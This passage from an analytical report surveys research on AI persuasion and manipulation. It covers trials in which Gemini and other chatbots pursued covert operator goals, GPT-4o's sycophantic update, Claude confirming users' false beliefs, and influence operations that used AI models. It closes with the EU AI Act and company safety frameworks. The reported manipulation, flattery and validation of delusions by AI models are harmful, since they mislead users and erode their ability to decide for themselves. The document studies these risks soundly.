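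Some of the difference may also be a matter of emphasis. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work by Hackenburg and colleagues as evidence that personalised models are more persuasive. An effect can be real, statistically significant and small, so all three descriptions may be accurate.

One reason to expect small effects is that psychological profiles are imprecise. Suppose a campaign has one letter for extraverts and one for introverts, and each persuades 40% of the readers it suits and 30% of the others. The campaign would persuade 40% of readers if it knew everyone's personality, and 35% if it sent the letters at random. If it instead inferred personality from people's posts, with Chiron's average correlation of 0.39, and the scores followed a bell curve, about 63% of readers would get the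 right letter. The campaign would then persuade 36.3%, a gain of 1.3 percentage points out of a possible 5.

A campaign doesn't always need psychology to target people. The earlier example of the letters about parking and rents used invented numbers to show how a planner works. In that example, the campaign only had to know who owned a home, and targeting added 15 points. The finding by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that real gains from targeting are usually much smaller.

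This counts against the strongest claims about individual prediction, such as that a model could find, for each voter, the one message that would persuade them. It does little to reduce the danger from forecasts about groups, since a campaign that finds the most persuasive set of facts can send it to everybody.

Persuasion by facts is also less clearly manipulation, because a letter full of accurate traffic figures gives its readers reasons. The letter could still mislead them by leaving out every figure that favours the scheme, much as the adversary in the two-squares task hid the rewards on one side. The personalisation in these studies is modest compared with what a news app could do with years of a reader's clicks. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques for future work.

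### Following a belief through a conversation

Most persuasion studies ask people what they believe before and after a conversation, but Moore and colleagues also asked after every message. Their participants rated a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the other side, usually for four turns.

The researchers tested GPT-5 on ordinary debate topics, on personal decisions that participants brought themselves, and in spoken conversations. In all three cases, it shifted beliefs significantly more than chats about something unrelated did. A personal decision might be whether to leave a stressful job, which is closer to what someone wants from life than most debate topics are. However, the published group sizes appear to leave only nine people in the comparison group, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

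People differed greatly in how they responded. Of the 84 people whose ratings the researchers clustered, 44 ended only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, drifted partly back, and ended about 44 points closer. Clustering will divide even a smooth range of responses into groups, so there may not be two distinct types of people. The spread still matters to a campaign, because an average shift of 20 points could come from a mix of many people it can't persuade and many it can persuade easily.

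Moore and colleagues then asked whether software could stand in for the people. Researchers usually tell a language model to play someone with a given opinion. The team instead built a Bayesian network that connects the main claim to three or four supporting beliefs. A language model breaks each message into separate arguments, the network adjusts the probability of each belief, and the language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

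GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated conversations with this simulator 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for the ordinary role-playing model. Despite this difference in human likeness, the simulator and the role-playing model were almost equally accurate at predicting what particular participants ended up believing (average errors of 0.143 and 0.145).

The simulators differed more when the persuader made no argument and just repeated that the claim was true or false. This moved the role-playing model about 8 points more than GPT-5's arguments did, and the Bayesian simulator about 7 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the role-playing model by less than a point, while the bare assertion moved it by 89.

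As a result, the choice of simulator changed which persuader looked best. Bare assertion came second of six persuaders against the role-playing model, ahead of four frontier models, but last against the Bayesian simulator.

A planner that tested its letters on role-playing readers might therefore choose a slogan over an argument. That would be a mistake if people resist slogans. Moore and colleagues assume they do but did not test this on their participants, and advertisers, who rely on repeating slogans, might disagree. A campaign would have to check its simulated readers against real ones. Moore and colleagues recognise that more faithful simulators would help people "optimize more effective manipulation" as well as study it.

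### Google DeepMind's trial of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind studied manipulation specifically in a trial of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The company also uses this kind of test in its safety assessments.

Each participant made a decision about public policy, money or health. In the policy studies, they said how strongly they supported a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked quickly but left many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

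The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group read six cards that favoured one side. The second group talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side and instructions not to deceive them or invent facts. For the third group, Gemini had the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques.

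Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up part of their bonus payment to donate, invest or try the supplement. They learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The table gives the share of people whose beliefs changed in each way. A belief "flips" when it crosses the midpoint towards the side that the cards or Gemini favoured. A belief "strengthens" when someone who started out neutral or already leaning towards that side moves at least half the remaining distance to the extreme.

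| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with covert goal | Gemini also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flips | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthens | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signs petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donates | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flips | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthens | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asks for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
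| Finance: invests bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flips | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: belief strengthens | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asks for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: pays for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was most effective in finance. When it was told to manipulate, the odds that someone's belief would flip were 3.4 times those in the card group, compared with 2.1 times in policy and 1.4 in health. Actions changed less than beliefs. Gemini significantly increased petition signing and investing, but the differences in donations, requests for an adviser and supplement trials could have been due to chance.

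On health questions, Gemini was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief when it was not instructed to manipulate. Participants found it repetitive on health, and the cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other users. Results also varied by country. On policy and health questions, for example, participants in India were more likely to act, although their beliefs strengthened less often.

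### Manipulative techniques and their success

To measure propensity, the researchers used a language model to search Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attacks on an out-group. They did this only for the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

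The instruction more than tripled the frequency of manipulative replies but did not significantly change any of the four policy outcomes. Outside policy, it increased some belief changes, mainly in health. The frequency of manipulation did not reliably predict its success, so Akbulut and colleagues want evaluators to measure propensity and efficacy separately.

People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These correlations don't establish which techniques work because, for example, Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective.

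The counts are uncertain. The language model that searched for cues agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human reviewers on only 57% of examples chosen to be difficult. A rate of 8.8% could change noticeably if "appeal to fear" were defined more strictly or more loosely.

Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. In the policy studies, they rated Gemini's helpfulness at 4.25 out of 5 without the instruction to manipulate and 4.24 with it. Their ratings of its balance fell slightly, from 3.70 without the instruction to 3.50 with it.

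In every conversation, the experimenters chose the side, told Gemini to argue for it and had it hide that aim. The trial therefore shows that Gemini could influence people for an operator and would do so when instructed. It gives no evidence that Gemini had a reason of its own to change anyone's mind.

In a further test, the researchers had another language model play the participant and added a condition in which Gemini only had to help with the decision. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of Gemini's replies in that condition, 22.3% when it had a covert goal, and 64.5% when it was also instructed to manipulate. Only the operator's instructions differed between conditions.

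The human trial's main weakness is that it had no such helpful version of Gemini. The control group read cards instead of talking to Gemini, so some of the difference, especially in finance, may have come from being able to ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues also tested only cases in which the AI talks directly to people. They did not test people who use a model to prepare campaign material, as the strategist did with his forty drafts.

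### A smaller trial with a neutral chatbot

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral chatbot. In the study, 233 people were given imaginary problems about shopping or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with friends. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for more than ten turns, and rated them again.

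Some talked to a neutral chatbot that tried to help. Others talked to one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, or to one that had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42.3% with the hidden aim and 41.5% with the hidden aim and tactics. In the shopping problems, the figures were 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two shopping figures, an inconsistency that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

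The hidden aim can explain the difference, since the neutral group also had a conversation with the chatbot. Adding the list of tactics didn't measurably increase the number of harmful choices, and in the shopping problems it may have made the chatbot's aim easier to notice. Without being asked, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the aim.

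The trial is small, with about 39 people in each of its six groups, and participants had no money or friendships at stake. People may follow a chatbot's advice more readily about an imaginary purchase than a real one. But in both this trial and the much larger Gemini trial, a one-line goal produced most of the effect, so an operator needs no expertise in manipulation, which matters for regulation. A filter that checked only for guilt trips and false urgency would miss much of the influence.

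Newer models have surpassed every model used as a persuader in these trials. The results are probably a minimum for current capability, since a better model should be able to persuade at least as well. Propensity to manipulate could have risen or fallen, because developers can train a model to refuse covert goals or unintentionally make it more likely to follow them. Gemini 3 Pro's 8.8% is therefore a poor guide to how its successors behave.

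The trials also measured people's answers within minutes of the conversation. Some of these effects may last, since Moore and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with an AI changed beliefs for weeks, but those beliefs were about conspiracies, which new facts can correct. Someone who puts more of an imaginary thousand pounds into a risky fund has changed their estimate of what the fund will earn, but their tolerance for risk may not have changed.

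## Records from deployed systems and the rules that assign responsibility

Records from deployed chatbots have no control group, but they come from people making real decisions. In some of the disclosed cases, training gave the model a tendency that its developer did not want. In others, a customer used the model to pursue an aim they already had.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

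OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe and in line with its written rules. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

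Users' reactions also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Consequence-invariant training would rule out both the reward and choosing a version by how users react to it.

The case is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a deployed model behave worse, as it did in experiments with simulated users, but the update combined several changes, so we can't tell from the case how much the ratings contributed. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim that the model's standing instructions had differed between the two versions in ways that could explain the flattery. If so, some of the behaviour came from the operator's instructions rather than from training. Steven Adler,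 a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the model clearly had "different goals" from those the company wanted. That may be too strong, since a model that had only picked up a habit of agreeing would have behaved the same way.

Nothing OpenAI published suggests that predicting individuals mattered much. OpenAI saw ChatGPT's memory of facts about users make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI also published no measurements of whether the flattery changed what anyone believed or wanted.

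### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used a small language model to discard irrelevant conversations and a larger one to rate the rest for three patterns. A conversation has "reality distortion potential" if it could leave the user with false beliefs, "value judgment distortion potential" if the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, and "action distortion potential" if the user lets it make personal decisions or write messages that carry them out.

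The researchers mostly rated the potential for harm because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone had valued beforehand. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
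| Signs that a user's value judgments had been distorted | None found |

Severe cases were rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first figure would mean about 76,000 cases. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three patterns, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

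When Claude distorted people's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them. A user would suspect, for example, that relatives were organising surveillance, Claude would reply with something like "CONFIRMED", and the user would build on the answer. Outright invention was rare. In other conversations, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In the first pattern, the user chose the direction and Claude didn't push back as a friend might have, whereas a recommender pulls everyone towards whatever gets clicks.

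The last row of the table is the closest to preference shaping but the least informative, because the method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. It would miss any shift in values that the user didn't notice.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave much lower ratings when they had apparently acted against their own values. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage only the harm that users notice and would encourage the rest.

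These figures don't prove that people like being misled, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. A person in distress may be grateful for sympathy. The patterns also became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users, or the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed.

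Developers often train on a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer, instead of on raw ratings. To test whether such a model favours disempowering answers, the researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit them and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these answers. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the picks would have risen as the sets grew, but it barely changed in either direction.

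Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. That may be why it didn't share the bias in the raw ratings, though it didn't correct the problem. The test was fairly mild, since choosing the best of 32 answers puts much less pressure on a model than training it on the same scores.

The study did not test whether Claude's knowledge of individual users mattered, and it provides little evidence about the campaign strategist. The first filter removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so it might have excluded his. The residents who received his letters would not appear in the data.

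### Influence operations

AI companies' threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned, are the best public source on people like the strategist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes one of the first detailed cases, a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for clients in several countries. The clients supplied the political aims, and Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing went viral.

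More recent operations have profiled their targets in greater detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, including a platform that an Istanbul technology company sold for use in Malaysian elections. Its operators used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records and targeted all 222 constituencies on race, religion and royalty. In another case, a network that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. The network also used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological dossiers on dozens of people in Iran.

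Anthropic and OpenAI rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. OpenAI's cases include a Chinese campaign against American data centres (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026) and a fake think tank promoted from Russia (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

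| Operation | Use of profiling or testing | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform | Voters sorted by constituency | Category Two |
| Iranian opposition network | Dossiers on individuals | Category Two |
| Campaign against US data centres | Plans to test topics, formats and audiences | Category One |
| Fake think tank | None reported | Low end of Category Three |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | None reported | Category Four |

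The two operations with the most detailed profiles did not spread far, while the radio operation, which had a broadcaster, did. This comparison is crude because reach doesn't measure persuasion. A dossier may help someone persuade one person in a private chat, which the Breakout Scale would not capture. But Anthropic does not report that the dossiers changed anyone's mind. The case shows that operators want predictions about individuals and can get them, but not whether those predictions help them persuade people.

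*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes something close to a natural experiment. A Russian-linked user generated seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X, each from a different account. The most viewed post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. The difference in followers probably explains most of the gap in views, although the posts were not identical, and view counts don't show whether readers believed them.

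Two other cases come closer to using predictions about particular people. Anthropic found that an operator in China used Claude to identify people in Syria whose money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment might make them open to recruitment as informants on Uyghur fighters. The operator did not speak Arabic, so Claude drafted the approaches, translated the replies and gave advice during the conversations. Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to inform. The operator also looked for targets with relatives still in Xinjiang. Using those relatives as leverage would be coercion, which could work without any insight into the target's psychology.

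The other case is a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia. The scammers aimed advertisements at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and had ChatGPT write daily reports listing the final payment they expected from each victim. Their own records suggested that they took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason the scam drew people in, but nobody compared them with untargeted ones. The estimates of each victim's final payment may also have been guesswork.

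A refusal by one model does not necessarily stop a campaign. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. The campaign seems to have failed, since none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

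The disclosed cases are a selected sample. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones it had found, and it often catches operations before they have an audience, so they look less effective than they might have become. Companies may never notice operations that run their own models. The companies also have interests at stake, most obviously when OpenAI reports on a campaign against data centres and against OpenAI. The reports can show that people try to use AI for covert influence, and roughly how, but not how often it happens or how well the best attempts work.

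### Cambridge Analytica and simulated audiences

Much of the public fear of psychological targeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and worked for Republican campaigns in the 2016 American election. It advertised that it had thousands of data points on every American adult. When the UK's Information Commissioner closed her investigation in 2020, she reported that the company had mostly used widely available methods and that its own staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions. She found that it had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum. Regulators established that the company had misused data, but they did not establish that its profiles had changed votes.

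Newer firms sell simulated audiences. Aaru, an American start-up, creates populations of AI agents and asks them how they would respond to a product, message or candidate. Simile, another start-up, grew out of Stanford research that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents matched those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

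That is a strong result for predicting individuals' existing opinions, but not for predicting how a message would change them. To show that a simulated audience helps predict such changes, a firm would have to choose some messages using the simulation and others without it, send both sets to randomly chosen people, and compare the results. Such a firm is still the nearest commercial equivalent of the campaign's model, since it can sell forecasts of people's reactions and leave its clients to act on them.

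### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

If the strategist buys the forecasts for his forty letters from such a firm, the most relevant ban in the European Union is in Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

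The word "effect" matters for the news app because its engineers never meant to change the man's politics. The Act's preamble adds that neither the provider nor the deployer needs to have intended significant harm. The word "purposefully" suggests that some intent is required, although the European Commission's guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. Significant harm would be the hardest part to show. A shift to harsher politics probably would not qualify, and the same problem would arise in a case about GPT-4o's flattery.

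For the forecasting firm, the difficult word is "deploys". Its model is clearly an AI system, because the Act's definition includes systems that produce predictions. But the manipulative technique, if there is one, is in the letter, which a person wrote and sent. The answer changes as software takes over more of the work:

| Arrangement | Who might answer under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| The firm returns percentages and the strategist picks and sends a letter | Unclear, because a person uses the technique |
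| The campaign's program scores drafts and sends the best | The campaign, which built and uses the combined system |
| The firm's service picks and sends the letters | The firm as provider and the campaign as deployer |

A provider, roughly, is whoever develops a system and offers it or puts it into service under their own name, and a deployer is whoever uses it professionally. If the campaign logs in to the firm's model, the campaign is probably a deployer. If the firm runs the model itself and emails the campaign a spreadsheet, the firm is both provider and deployer, and the campaign has arguably only bought the model's output.

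The Act's list of high-risk systems, which must meet extra requirements, includes those intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising or optimising a campaign "from an administrative or logistical point of view". The firm could claim this exemption because residents would see the letter but never the percentages. The residents could reply that choosing the most persuasive message is not logistics, and the text does not settle which of them is right.

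Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe the same difficulty with AI agents in general. The Act assigns duties to roles such as provider, deployer, importer and distributor, but an agent may combine components from several companies that don't fit neatly into those roles. They call for models of responsibility that identify which decisions each party controls, what evidence it has and when it should have to step in. The strategist controls the decision, while the firm has the evidence in its log and could also have refused to answer or installed a guardrail. Jenkins and colleagues warn that logs kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance, and a log of forecasts about named voters would be a good example.

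### The Code of Practice and company frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering forecasts. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines this risk as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. "Enabling" is broad enough to include a model that never interacts with the people it helps to influence.

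These duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Two of the models of human behaviour described earlier, Cross-Centaur and the one from *ODYSSIM*, have only 8 billion parameters and would almost certainly fall below that threshold. If the firm adapted a larger company's model, the original developer would usually keep the duty to assess it, but may not know that the firm is using it to rank campaign letters.

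The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", causing harm on a severe scale. The residents never interact with the forecasting model, so the threshold, read literally, would not cover it, however useful it was to the campaign. The company's trial of Gemini 3 Pro also focused on interactions with the model.

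In April 2025, shortly before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude for deceptive political campaigns. If the forecasting firm rents its model from either company, it has to follow that company's rules and could lose access for breaking them. A firm with its own model would not have to follow them. The strategist could also argue that Anthropic's rule allows forty truthful but one-sided letters because they are not deceptive.

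After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when users liked the new version. This should help catch another sycophantic model. But a model that accurately predicts which letter will work for a campaign would pass the same review, because it behaves exactly as its developer intended.
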